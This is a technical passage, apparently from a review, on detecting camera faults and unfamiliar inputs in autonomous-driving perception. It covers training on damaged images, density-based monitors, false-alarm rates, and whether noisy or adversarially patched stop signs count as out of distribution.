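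Atif's doctoral thesis (2023) gives detailed scores for the same experiment. The table shows the best network's accuracy under the most harmful configuration of each failure.

| Test images | Italian signs, regular | Italian signs, augmented | Belgian signs, regular | Belgian signs, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Banding | 90.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
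| Dead pixels | 84.9% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| Blur | 78.0% | 97.5% | 86.2% | 99.7% |
| Ice | 36.2% | 89.4% | 60.3% | 97.6% |

The training reduced errors on clean images from 82 to 0 among 12,570 German test images, from 46 to 9 among 1,159 Italian ones, and from 7 to 3 among 2,505 Belgian ones. Training takes longer because the network has to process many more images, but the trained network runs as fast as before.

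The failures may not fully explain the better scores on clean images. Each network went through its training set ten times, but the augmented set contained 104 versions of every photograph, so the augmented networks had about 104 times as much training. The thesis mentions using only half of the augmented set, which would make it 52 times. The study does not report results for a regular network trained for equally long, which would have been a fairer comparison.

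Ice, noise, wrong brightness and, to a lesser extent, broken lenses remained difficult. Ice is hard because some of the overlaid pictures cover much of the sign. On a noise scale that went up to 5, the regular InceptionV3 did no better than guessing on German signs at 0.6, while the augmented networks stayed above 90% accuracy at levels below 1.

Darkening and brightening the images affected the networks differently. On the study's brightness scale, 1 is the original image, 0.1 is almost black and 15 is almost white. The regular networks handled levels from 0.3 to 1.5. The augmented ones also handled darker images, but their accuracy fell seriously on overexposed Italian and Belgian signs, probably because brightening destroys more information. If the program multiplies the pixel values, a level of 0.1 leaves about 26 of the 256 shades, whereas a level of 6 turns every value above 42 into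 pure white. A real camera also produces more visible noise in the dark, so the simulated dark images were probably too easy.

### What the explanation maps showed

Both studies used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each area of an image contributed to a network's answer and shows the result as a heat map. In the 2022 study, AlexNet relied on strong features scattered across the sign, while InceptionV3's strongest features lay close together. The researchers think InceptionV3 was the least robust because one scratch could cover everything it relied on.

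The maps in the 2023 study show that the regular version of MobileNetV2 used many weak features from all over the image, with weights of around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, while the augmented version used a few stronger ones, with weights of around 10⁻⁵. Atif and colleagues conclude that relying on fewer features was an advantage.

The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If a network is vulnerable because it depends on a small area, training it to use fewer features should make it more vulnerable, unless those features are far apart. The 2023 maps also cover only four clean images, each chosen because the augmented network classified it correctly and the regular one did not. They may help explain the augmented network's better scores on clean images, but they are weak evidence of how well it tolerates a broken camera.

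### Failures left out of training

The augmented networks were trained and tested on the same 103 configurations. The test photographs were new, but the 36 dirt patterns were the same as in training. A network could therefore score well by learning to ignore those patterns and still fail on a smear of a different shape.

One part of the 2023 study does test unfamiliar failures. The researchers trained 13 more versions of MobileNetV2 on Italian signs, each using clean images and images with a single type of failure, and tested every version on all the types. For 12 of the 13 failures, training on that same failure improved accuracy most. Training on dirt, for example, raised the lowest accuracy on dirty images from 74% to 96%. For condensation, training on broken lenses helped most.

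So some of the benefit carries over to other failures, but the network needed examples of many types to withstand them all. A more realistic test would train on 12 types and test on the thirteenth, because a developer who trains on every known failure mainly has to worry about unknown ones. In *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025) note that other training methods also improve robustness but struggle with types of image damage absent from training.

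The range of failure strengths also has gaps, since the brightness settings jump from 1.5 to 6. Each image has only one failure, although a real camera can be both scratched and out of focus. Neither study tested a physically damaged camera.

Training on damaged images can't help with a frozen frame at all, because the picture itself is undamaged.

### When the detector falls silent

An OOD detector that compares each camera image with the network's training data has a good chance of flagging a picture taken through a dirty lens if the training set contains only clean images. When the developers add dirty images to the training set, the same picture becomes in-distribution under the first meaning of the term. It is still outside the specified domain if the specification requires a clean lens.

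The size of the effect depends on how the developers set the threshold. They commonly set it to accept 95% of the reference data. If the reference data is the augmented training set, 103 of every 104 pictures in it show a failure. The detector rejects 5% of the whole set, so it flags only about 5% of the failed pictures, even if it accepts every clean one.

Collecting evidence over many frames doesn't solve this. The monitor in the cracked-windscreen example relied on a check that flagged 30% of cracked frames. If retraining lowers that rate to 5%, the chance of an alarm falls from 92% to 0.3%, which is also the chance of an alarm with intact glass.

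The car still needs the repair because its pedestrian detector uses the same camera and may never have been trained on dirty images. The dirt can also thicken beyond what the sign classifier tolerates, and without an earlier warning, the first symptom could be a missed stop sign. The tolerated dirt is a latent fault under the safety engineers' definition.

Some designs also rely on the unfamiliarity score to handle the failure. *Object Classification Based on Unsupervised Learned Multi-Modal Features For Overcoming Sensor Failures* describes a system that switches between single-sensor and multi-sensor classifiers depending on how close the input is to the training data. On a standard collection of 3D objects, it was 14% more accurate than late fusion when the point cloud was noisy and 6% more when the image was noisy. If the developers added noisy data to the reference set, the system might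 no longer switch away from a noisy sensor.

The simplest remedy is to give the detector its own reference set of images only from healthy cameras. The detector should preferably not use the augmented network's internal values. That network has learned to give the same answer with and without dirt, so its internal values for clean and dirty images may have become similar too.

### Tolerating and reporting

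The Florence group had planned a detector from the start. *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition System* (Atif, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2021) proposed one that would check each image for failures before the network classified it. In his thesis, Atif compares this approach with training the network on failed images. A network trained on failures always gives an answer and needs no additional program while the car is driving, whereas a detector has to run alongside the network, and the system needs a plan for the images the detector rejects.

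He then combined them, placing a "camera failure detector" in front of the augmented network. The detector's training labels record whether the augmented network classified each image correctly, not whether the camera had failed. Dirty images therefore count as acceptable if the network classifies them correctly, and clean images count as failures if it gets them wrong. This is useful for avoiding wrong answers, but a detector that learned these labels perfectly would never report dirt on images that the network classifies correctly.

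The combination performed better than the augmented network alone, but reduced availability, the share of images that receive an answer, to below 100%. To balance the two, Atif used a score modelled on F1, a standard measure that takes the harmonic mean of two quantities. With accuracy A and availability V, this would be

F = 2AV / (A + V)

A network with 97% accuracy and no detector would score 98.5%. If a detector raised the accuracy to 99.5% by rejecting 5% of the images, the score would fall to 97.2%, even though the share of wrong answers would drop from 3% to about 0.5%. The score penalizes a rejected image at least as much as a wrong answer. This is too strict for a single frame, because another picture of the sign follows a thirtieth of a second later, but it may be reasonable for a permanent fault, because the detector could reject every picture until the car has passed the sign.

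Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested corruption detectors and misclassification detectors among five strategies. The detectors discarded a large share of the images that the network would have misclassified, along with some that it would have classified correctly. Those lost answers are avoidable if a corruption alarm doesn't automatically block the network. The car can treat the state of the camera and the reliability of the answer as separate signals:

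| Camera check | Answer check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Reliable | Use the answer |
| Faulty | Reliable | Use the answer and request cleaning or repair |
| Healthy | Unreliable | Discard the answer and save the image for the developers |
| Faulty | Unreliable | Discard the answer, rely on other sensors and restrict driving |

The second row combines tolerating a fault with reporting it. Training on failed images can enlarge the restricted domain R(h), the conditions in which the car may drive with its sensors in state h. The car can use this larger domain only if it knows h, and it cannot learn h from a network that gives the same answer through clean and dirty glass.

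## Measuring how unfamiliar a driving image is

A camera check independent of the sign classifier needs its own measure of what a normal image looks like. The first OOD detectors used the perception network's confidence in its answer. Later detectors measured how far an image lies from the training data, at first with values from inside the perception network and more recently with values from a separate, much larger network.

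### From confidence to distance

A classifier first calculates one raw value, called a logit, for each class. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential function in softmax turns a moderate lead in one logit into a probability close to 100%. With three classes and logits of 5, 0 and 0, the first class gets 98.7%. A sign classifier can therefore assign a probability close to 100% to one of its forty signs when the image shows a cow.

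Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, changed both the training and the score to avoid this. Their method is now mainly of historical interest. During training, a second network generates artificial pictures that lie near the boundaries between classes, and the classifier learns to divide its confidence equally on them. After training, the researchers calculate the average logit vector μ for each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the logits vary and which of them vary together. They then compare each new object with the average for its predicted class. One of the measures they tried is based on the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

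D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where normal data varies a lot. Take two uncorrelated features with an average of zero and variances of 4 and 1. The formula becomes D² = x₁²/4 + x₂²/1. The point (4, 0) scores 16/4 = 4, while (0, 3) scores 9/1 = 9, although it is nearer to the centre. If the data follows a Gaussian distribution, 13.5% of normal points score above 4 but only 1.1% score above 9. A detector that accepts 95% of normal points has a threshold of about 6, so it accepts the first point and flags the second.

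Nitsch and colleagues tested this on cropped pictures of road users from KITTI and nuScenes, with ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar data. The Mahalanobis version did worse than cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores the spread of the data. On nuScenes, the area under the precision–recall curve for familiar objects was 67% with the Mahalanobis distance, 75% with softmax and 92% with cosine similarity. They suspect that a better estimate of the covariance would improve the Mahalanobis results. In one example, softmax classed a Viennese horse-drawn carriage as familiar, while cosine similarity flagged it as unfamiliar.

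Their other measure, detection accuracy, is less informative. On KITTI, three methods scored exactly 84.61%. That is probably the share of ImageNet pictures in the test, in which case a detector that flagged everything would score the same. The best method reached 89.61%. The ImageNet pictures also include some cars, which counted as unfamiliar. Because the method scores crops, another program has to find an object before the method can flag it.

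### Two meanings of one score

Most later studies report two other numbers. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images a detector catches against the share of normal images it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to give normal images the higher scores.

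AUROC doesn't say how the detector performs at any particular threshold. For that, researchers report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, or FPR95. Unfortunately, they disagree about which images are the positives:

- If unfamiliar images are the positives, the developers set the threshold to catch 95% of them. FPR95 is then the share of normal images that the detector wrongly flags.
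- If normal images are the positives, the developers set the threshold to accept 95% of them. FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses, and the false alarm rate is 5% by construction.

An FPR95 of 10% therefore means 10% false alarms under the first definition and 10% missed images under the second.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) uses the first definition. It compares three monitors (plain softmax confidence, ODIN and OpenMax) on four image classifiers. ODIN makes a small calculated change to the image, which affects confidence more when the image is familiar. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class, based on how far the network's internal values lie from those of the training images. The results show how unstable such monitors can be, but they are limited evidence about driving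 scores because the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles.

One of the three unfamiliar sets was pure random noise. With three of the classifiers, every monitor separated noise from real pictures with an AUROC above 0.83. With the fourth, an older design called VGG16, the AUROC was 0.33 for softmax and 0.06 for both ODIN and OpenMax, which means ODIN and OpenMax rated noise as more normal than real pictures almost every time. Henriksson and colleagues explain that noise stimulated this network more strongly than its training images had.

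They also tested versions of the classifiers saved at different points in training. Versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point could differ by up to 10 points of AUROC on one unfamiliar set and 20 on another. A developer who retrains a perception network would therefore have to retest its monitor, even if the network's accuracy hasn't changed.

### Mahalanobis distance on real streets

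The same group's *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) applies the Mahalanobis distance to semantic segmentation of driving images, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. The researchers used three networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. For each of 19 classes, they calculated the mean and covariance of the network's outputs for up to a million correctly classified training pixels. The monitor then rejects a pixel if its output lies too far from the mean of its predicted class.

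Rejecting pixels should lower the share of errors among those that remain, but it leaves more of the image without a prediction. Henriksson and colleagues measured these two effects as risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of pixels the monitor accepts. To calculate risk, they divided the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then subtracted the result from 1. Their example of a safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%.

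| Test images | Coverage at 15% risk, three networks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other German cities | 98–99% | 0.88–0.89 |
| KITTI validation set, Karlsruhe | 46–93% | 0.72–0.79 |
| A2D2, southern Germany | 0–43% | 0.61–0.69 |
| BDD100K, United States | Below 1% | 0.61–0.73 |

On the American images, the monitor had to reject almost everything to meet the risk limit. The networks made more mistakes on these images, and the low AUROC shows that the distance also became worse at separating correct pixels from wrong ones. This is probably because the distance depends only on the network's output, which can look similar for confident mistakes and confident correct answers. With one network, a stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk.

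Some BDD100K cameras don't face forwards, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so part of the measured risk may come from mismatched labels rather than distance from Germany. The study also made the monitor's task easier by trying 60 thresholds for each image, spread between that image's smallest and largest distances. Henriksson and colleagues call this infeasible in operation, where a car needs a threshold that its developers have fixed in advance.

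### From a frame to a density

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) build their monitor on a vision foundation model, a large general-purpose network trained on a broad collection of images. The monitor doesn't use the perception network, so it suits a car company that buys its perception software from a supplier and can't look inside it.

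In the first of the method's four steps, the monitor passes the whole frame through the model's image encoder. One common type, the vision transformer, cuts the frame into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Many layers then combine information from different patches. The encoder outputs a single feature vector of 512 to 1,536 numbers for the whole frame. The individual numbers have no simple meaning, but frames with similar content and appearance tend to get similar vectors. The developers use the encoder without training it further.

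Second, they run the perception network's training images through the same encoder. The resulting vectors represent normal driving as it appears in the training set.

Third, they fit a model of where this cloud is dense and where it is thin. Keser and colleagues compared five ways to do this. Two of them use cosine similarity, either to every training vector or only to their average. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the normal vectors. A Gaussian mixture model describes the cloud as a sum of K bell-shaped clusters:

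p(f) = Σₖ πₖ · N(f; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here f is the feature vector of a frame, πₖ is the weight of cluster k, and N is the normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ. With a single cluster, the logarithm of p(f) is a constant minus D²/2, so the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. More clusters can represent several kinds of normal scene, but they need a lot of data. One cluster over 1,024 features has 525,824 parameters, and Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images.

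The fifth method, a normalizing flow, trains a small network g to transform the cloud into a standard bell curve. The density of a frame is then

log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J(f)|

The matrix J contains the derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for how g stretches and squeezes space. To keep the calculation simple, each step of the flow leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate how to scale and shift the other half. A flow can describe irregular clouds of points that don't form a few neat clusters.

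Fourth, the developers choose a threshold for the density. Suppose they have 500 normal frames, the size of the Cityscapes validation set, that were not used to fit the model. They rank these by density and put the threshold just above the 25 lowest. The monitor then accepts 95% of normal frames and flags any new frame whose density is below the threshold. Choosing the threshold this way needs no unfamiliar frames, although the study also mentions using a few.

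The monitor produces one result for the whole frame and doesn't show which part is unfamiliar. Keser and colleagues prefer a single result because a detector that evaluates millions of pixels separately has far more chances to raise a false alarm.

### What the benchmark found

The study covers 19 encoders from four families. CLIP was trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and Grounding DINO was trained to find objects that match a text description. DINO and DINOv2 were trained on pictures without labels. The table shows one encoder from each of three families, each combined with a normalizing flow. It reports FPR95 under the second definition, which is the share of unfamiliar frames that the monitor missed while it accepted 95% of normal ones.

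| Unfamiliar frames | Kind of shift | Grounding DINO (SwinB) | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cargo and other real obstacles | Semantic | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Artificially inserted objects | Semantic | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | Covariate | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | Covariate | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | Covariate | 5% | 47% | 80% |
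| Artificial raindrops on the lens | Covariate | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | Covariate | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | Covariate | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | Covariate | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | Covariate | 4% | 3% | 28% |
| Indian roads | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The normal frames came from the ACDC dataset for the four real weather conditions and from Cityscapes for the other rows. ACDC pairs each bad-weather image with a clear image of the same place.

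Grounding DINO with a flow gave the best results overall. It missed 2% of the inserted objects, but 58% when a Gaussian mixture replaced the flow as the density model. On the real obstacles, CLIP's larger encoder did better with simpler density models, missing 23% with a mixture and 37% with a flow. Reporting the best of 95 combinations (19 encoders, each with five density models) somewhat overstates how well the approach would work for a developer who had to choose one before seeing the test results.

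DINOv2 did worst in almost every row, although its training data included Cityscapes and ACDC images. This may be because its training rewards similar vectors for differently coloured, cropped or blurred versions of a picture. This helps an encoder recognise a street in any weather but removes some of the information a monitor uses to detect unfamiliar images, just as a sign classifier trained on dirty images can become less sensitive to dirt.

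Older detectors mostly performed poorly when Keser and colleagues attached them to a segmentation network. One exception was GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients. It missed none of the raindrop frames and 6% of those with dense fog, but 94% of those with inserted objects. Many of these detectors were made for classifiers that give one label per picture, so segmentation may put them at a disadvantage. Training the encoder on a larger collection of images didn't always help. With the same type of flow, a ResNet50 encoder trained only on ImageNet missed 25% of the frames with dense fog, while CLIP's version missed 53%.

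The perfect score on Indian roads is hard to interpret. Those images differ from Cityscapes in traffic and buildings, but also in the camera, its position and the image processing, and the test can't show which difference the monitor detected. A monitor that reacts to the camera would help find a defective one, but it would also flag every frame after the manufacturer switched to a new camera model.

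The study tested whether a frame's density was related to the perception network's performance. One segmentation network had an average overlap score of 43.6% on all the Indian images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter of them. Familiarity was therefore related to performance, but gaining less than six points required discarding three quarters of the frames.

Flare and raindrops are the benchmark's closest examples to sensor faults. It has no dead pixels, banding, sensor noise, defocus or cracked glass, and a monitor's score on raindrops can't be used to predict how it would handle those faults. Even the two kinds of rain gave very different results. Grounding DINO detected all the artificial drops on the lens but missed 35% of the frames with real rain. Those frames mostly show wet roads after a shower, with a clear lens, so they differ less from normal ones.

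This is a reason to be cautious about Valeo's 2023 report of 100% correct detection on synthetic data. Like the traffic-sign classifiers, a detector can learn a program's particular patterns of rain or dirt instead of the fault itself. A perfect score on a finite test also doesn't prove that a detector is perfect. If it makes no mistakes on 500 images, its true error rate could still be about 0.6%, or about 650 wrong answers an hour at thirty frames a second. Artificial images aren't always easier than real ones, though, since CLIP missed more frames with dense artificial fog than with real fog.

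### Why a blank image can score as normal

Some models that estimate the likelihood of an image assign higher likelihoods to blank or blurred pictures than to any real street scene. They may therefore miss a covered lens, which should be the easiest fault to find because the image is almost uniformly dark or grey.

Many of these models work directly on the pixels. They predict each value from those before it and multiply the probabilities:

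p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

From smooth areas in the training pictures, such as sky and asphalt, the model learns that a grey pixel usually follows other grey pixels. In a blank picture, this prediction is right every time. In a street scene, leaves, windows and number plates make many pixels hard to predict. Suppose the model gives the correct value a probability of 50% in smooth areas and 5% in detailed ones. Over only 1,000 pixel values, the smooth area's likelihood is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as high. A completely blank frame can therefore get a high likelihood even though the training data contained none. Blur also raises the likelihood because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

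A related problem with any density in many dimensions is that it can be highest where normal frames practically never occur. If frames have 1,000 independent features, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1, the squared distance of a normal frame from the centre is about 1,000 and practically never below 800. The density is highest at the centre, so a detector that flags only low densities would accept a frame there as normal. Developers can guard against this by also flagging unusually high densities.

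The monitors in Keser and colleagues' benchmark estimate the density of feature vectors, so the argument about neighbouring pixels doesn't apply to them directly. The density of a blank frame would depend on the encoder. The fog results are mildly encouraging, because fog also removes contrast and most encoders detected dense fog more easily than light fog. But DINOv2 missed more than half of the dense fog, and the benchmark has no blank or strongly blurred frames. Instead of density, a car could use the spatial variance that Hu used to find missing data, which falls close to zero when the lens is uniformly covered and takes almost no time to calculate.

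### 5,400 false alarms an hour

A detector that accepts 95% of normal frames can still flag thousands of them an hour. A camera with 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, and if all of them are normal, the detector flags 5%, or 5,400. A car with six such cameras would get 32,400 false alarms an hour.

Most flags would also be wrong when something unfamiliar occasionally appears. Suppose one frame in a thousand shows lost cargo on the road and the detector catches 84% of those, as the best combination in the benchmark did. In an hour, it would flag about 91 frames correctly and 5,395 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. The benchmark's results don't show this problem because its test sets seem to contain about as many unfamiliar frames as normal ones.

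Raising an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if they were independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. With independent false alarms, the chance that five given frames are all flagged would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But at 50 km/h, the car moves less than half a metre between frames. If an unusual shadow or a colourful shop front triggers the detector once, it will probably trigger it again a thirtieth of a second later.

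The table compares independent frames with a simple case of dependence, in which the frame after a falsely flagged one has a 95% chance of being falsely flagged too. In both cases, the detector flags 5% of all frames, and consecutive flagged frames count as one alarm.

| Flagged frames required | False alarms an hour, independent frames | False alarms an hour, dependent frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,130 | 270 |
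| 3 | 13 | 244 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 220 |
| 30 | Practically none | 61 |

Dependence between frames reduces the number of separate alarms at first, because the flags come in clusters that last two thirds of a second on average. But waiting for more frames then reduces false alarms far less than it would if the frames were independent. Even if the monitor waits a full second, it raises about one false alarm a minute. The 95% is an assumption. Developers would have to measure the real value on long recordings, because the benchmark contains only separate images.

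A monitor looking for a slow fault such as dirt has time to gather better evidence. It can compare frames from different streets, as with the cracked windscreen, and use a much stricter threshold. There isn't time for that when an obstacle is 50 metres ahead. It may therefore make sense to run the same density model with one threshold and waiting time for the state of the camera and another for the scene.

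Computing time also limits the choice of encoder. On a powerful data-centre graphics card, the Grounding DINO encoder with the best overall results processed about 16 full-resolution frames a second, too few for even one camera recording 30 frames a second. The CLIP encoders processed between 31 and 64. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames or shrinking the images. Skipping frames does little harm because neighbouring frames add little evidence. Shrinking the images could hide small obstacles and fine scratches, so developers would have to measure the scores again at the lower resolution.

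### Fog or a fallen tree?

An image can have a low density because of fog, a dirty lens or a fallen tree, and the density alone doesn't show which. A method published in October 2025 uses diffusion trajectories to distinguish between kinds of shift. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in small steps. The trajectory is the path an image takes through these steps as the noise increases or decreases.

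A trajectory can carry more information than a single density because different steps depend on different properties of the image. The model's corrections depend mostly on the scene's content and layout under heavy noise, when only large shapes are visible, and more on texture, sharpness and grain under light noise. In principle, slight blur in an image of an ordinary street should therefore make the trajectory unusual mainly at the low-noise steps, while a large, strange object should also affect the high-noise steps.

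This idea is hard to apply to street scenes. A piece of cargo 60 metres ahead covers few pixels and disappears under heavy noise, so it would show up in the same diffusion steps as blur or dirt. Thick dirt hides large shapes and could resemble a change of content. Using many steps also takes a lot of compute. At 50 steps per frame, a camera running at 30 frames a second would require 1,500 passes through the diffusion model every second, whereas the encoders in the foundation-model benchmark need one pass per frame.

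## Should noisy and adversarial images be flagged?

Grain in a camera image can come from a dark night or a failing sensor. An attacker can also alter an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network miss a stop sign. A single score for how unfamiliar an image is can't reliably tell these cases apart. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that for almost any such score, quite different collections of images can produce the same distribution of scores. Developers therefore have to decide for each kind of disturbance whether an alarm would help and which check should raise it.

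### Four kinds of disturbance

A healthy camera always produces some noise, because light arrives as photons at random moments. If a cell on the image sensor collects N photons on average, the number varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. In daylight, a cell might collect 10,000 photons, give or take 100, which is 1%. At night it might collect 100, give or take 10, which is 10%. If the camera brightens the night image until a grey wall has the same value as by day, 128 on a scale of 256, the noise rises from about 1.3 grey levels to about 13. The electronics add more noise, and the image processor removes some. All of this is normal, and a detector that flagged it would raise false alarms every night.

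A failing sensor produces more noise than expected for the light and exposure. The chip may be too hot, or its power supply may be unstable. An image taken at noon can then look just like a night image, and an OOD detector trained on night images may accept it. A better check is to compare the measured noise with the amount expected for the current exposure and temperature. Many image sensors have a few cells under an opaque cover. If the values from those cells start to fluctuate more than usual, the extra noise can't come from the scene.

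A damaged connection or a decoding error could produce an image of pure noise. Such an image contains no scene and therefore has no correct label, so the car loses nothing by rejecting it. Henriksson and colleagues found that some monitors rate these images as more normal than real pictures. A simpler test is to compare neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar values in a street scene but are unrelated in pure noise.

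An attacker designs an adversarial image to make the network give a wrong answer. One method is to work out how each pixel affects the answer and shift every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. This requires access to the data between the camera and the network. An adversarial patch concentrates a large change in a small printed area, so the attacker only needs access to the street. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes two other attacks, which disturb the camera from outside. Sound can blur the picture by disturbing the motion sensors of an image stabiliser, and electromagnetic interference can add coloured strips to the picture.

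The blurred picture resembles one taken with the broken stabiliser in Ceccarelli and Secci's catalogue, and the strips resemble the effect of a defect in the camera's electronics. The car can't rely on the picture whether a fault or an attack caused the problem, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them straight away. The distinction matters later, when somebody has to decide whether to replace the camera.

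### The same length, a different direction

An obvious way to look for an attack is to measure how strongly something has disturbed the image. The usual measure is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values:

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

A one-megapixel colour image has 3,000,000 values. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels has a length of about 2 · √3,000,000 ≈ 3,464. An adversarial change of at most 2 levels per value has a length of at most about 3,464.

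The change a patch makes to an image can have a similar length. If the camera has 1,250 pixels across a 40-degree view, a stop sign 75 cm wide and 32 metres away is about 42 pixels wide. A patch over a fifth of the sign covers about 300 pixels, or 900 colour values. If each value changes by 100 levels, the length of the change is 100 × √900 = 3,000.

| Change to the image | Values changed | Change per value | Length |
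|---|---|---|---|
| Faint random noise | 3,000,000 | Typically 2 levels | 3,464 |
| Adversarial change to all pixels | 3,000,000 | At most 2 levels | At most 3,464 |
| Patch on the stop sign | 900 | 100 levels | 3,000 |
| Ordinary noise at night | 3,000,000 | Typically 13 levels | 22,517 |

A threshold low enough to catch either attack would also reject ordinary night images, because their noise has more than six times the norm of either attack's perturbation.

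As in the flat-boundary example, what makes the adversarial change harmful is its direction. Suppose, again as a simplification, that small changes to this image alter the network's score for "stop sign" by

Δs = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Here wᵢ measures how strongly the score responds to value i. Suppose all the wᵢ have the same size, w, but different signs. With random noise, some terms raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. The total is typically about 2w · √n, or 3,464w. The attacker chooses the sign of each δᵢ so that every term lowers the score. The total is then 2w · n, or 6,000,000w, which is 1,732 times as large.

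If the network misses the sign once the score has dropped by 100,000w, random noise of this strength practically never causes a miss, but the attacker can lower the score by sixty times that amount. Real networks are more complicated, and some pixels matter much more than others. If only 1% of the values affected the score, all equally, the attacker's advantage over random noise would shrink from a factor of 1,732 to 173, which is still ample.

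An adversarial direction is defined only relative to a particular network. A monitor that uses a separate encoder, like the ones Keser and colleagues tested, has no direct information about that direction. Its independence from the network is useful for checking the camera but may be a weakness against attacks. Adversarial changes often mislead other networks too, so the encoder's feature vector may also shift, but not necessarily to a region where normal images are rare.

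### Four answers to one question

Some researchers count adversarial images as out of distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) survey work that treats adversarial and unfamiliar inputs together. They class adversarial changes as a covariate shift, and as the closest to the training data of all the shifts they describe. They favour a single defence against both kinds of input because it would need less computing and be easier to maintain. Jaziri and colleagues also list adversarial perturbations as an example of covariate shift, alongside sensor characteristics, and define covariate-shifted inputs as part of OOD data.

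In 2018, Lee and colleagues used a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance for both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. But according to Karunanayake and colleagues, such methods need different parameters for each task, such as weights and thresholds. A car that used one method for both tasks would therefore run two separately tuned versions of it.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms more narrowly, assigning semantic shift to OOD detection and covariate shift to the neighbouring field of anomaly detection. Under this division, an anomaly detector would handle a noisy image of a stop sign. The division is not strict, because the paper's list of OOD inputs includes changes in appearance caused by lighting or weather.

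In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues classify noise from a defective sensor as a covariate shift and treat adversarial inputs as a separate threat. They do so because adversarial inputs are designed to make a network fail with high confidence. Such inputs are likely to get past general-purpose monitors too, so the system needs a specific monitor for them.

Abrecht and colleagues say the problem lies in the network's brittleness, which attacks, sensor noise and weather can all expose. They name adversarial training and sensor fusion as mitigations for adversarial examples. They mention monitoring for unseen data in a different example, the unknown road sign.

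Both positions are useful for understanding the patched stop sign. It fits the definition of covariate shift, because the sign looks different and "stop" is still the correct label. That doesn't make it easy to detect, since the patch changes only 0.03% of the values in the image, and harmless graffiti or a clump of snow could change just as many. Jaziri and colleagues observed a related problem with small pictures of animals and vehicles. When these pictures were altered adversarially, several detectors scored them as closer to normal than pictures of butterflies or handwritten digits, which the network had never learned.

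If teams assign responsibility according to Li and colleagues' division, the team that looks for unknown objects can ignore both the patched sign and the noisy one, which is reasonable as long as another team looks for those signs.

The Bosch analysis best explains what to repair in the case of the patch. The camera works, the street is inside the ODD, and a person could easily read the sign, so the network is at fault. When a failing chip causes heavy noise, the network is only part of the problem. A better network might still find the sign, but the chip also needs replacing. (Abrecht and colleagues leave such cases aside because they assume a system without faults.) The analysis is less useful for a car already on the road, which has to use its current network until the developers improve it.

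Calling a patched sign out of distribution does little harm unless someone concludes from the name that an OOD detector will flag it. Each detector has to be tested to find out whether it does.

### How noise affects two driving tasks

Developers need to know how much ordinary noise a perception system tolerates. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collects 38 image alterations from the research literature and compares 32 of them on two tasks. In the first, the SegFormer network segmented computer-generated street scenes. In the second, a smaller network, DAVE-2, controlled the steering and speed of a simulated car on ten roads.

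They applied each alteration at five strengths. To set the strongest, they increased the alteration until they could no longer understand the scene, then went back one step. They scored segmentation by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure that Henriksson and colleagues also used. They scored driving by the share of drives that reached the end of the road in time, in each of two simulators.

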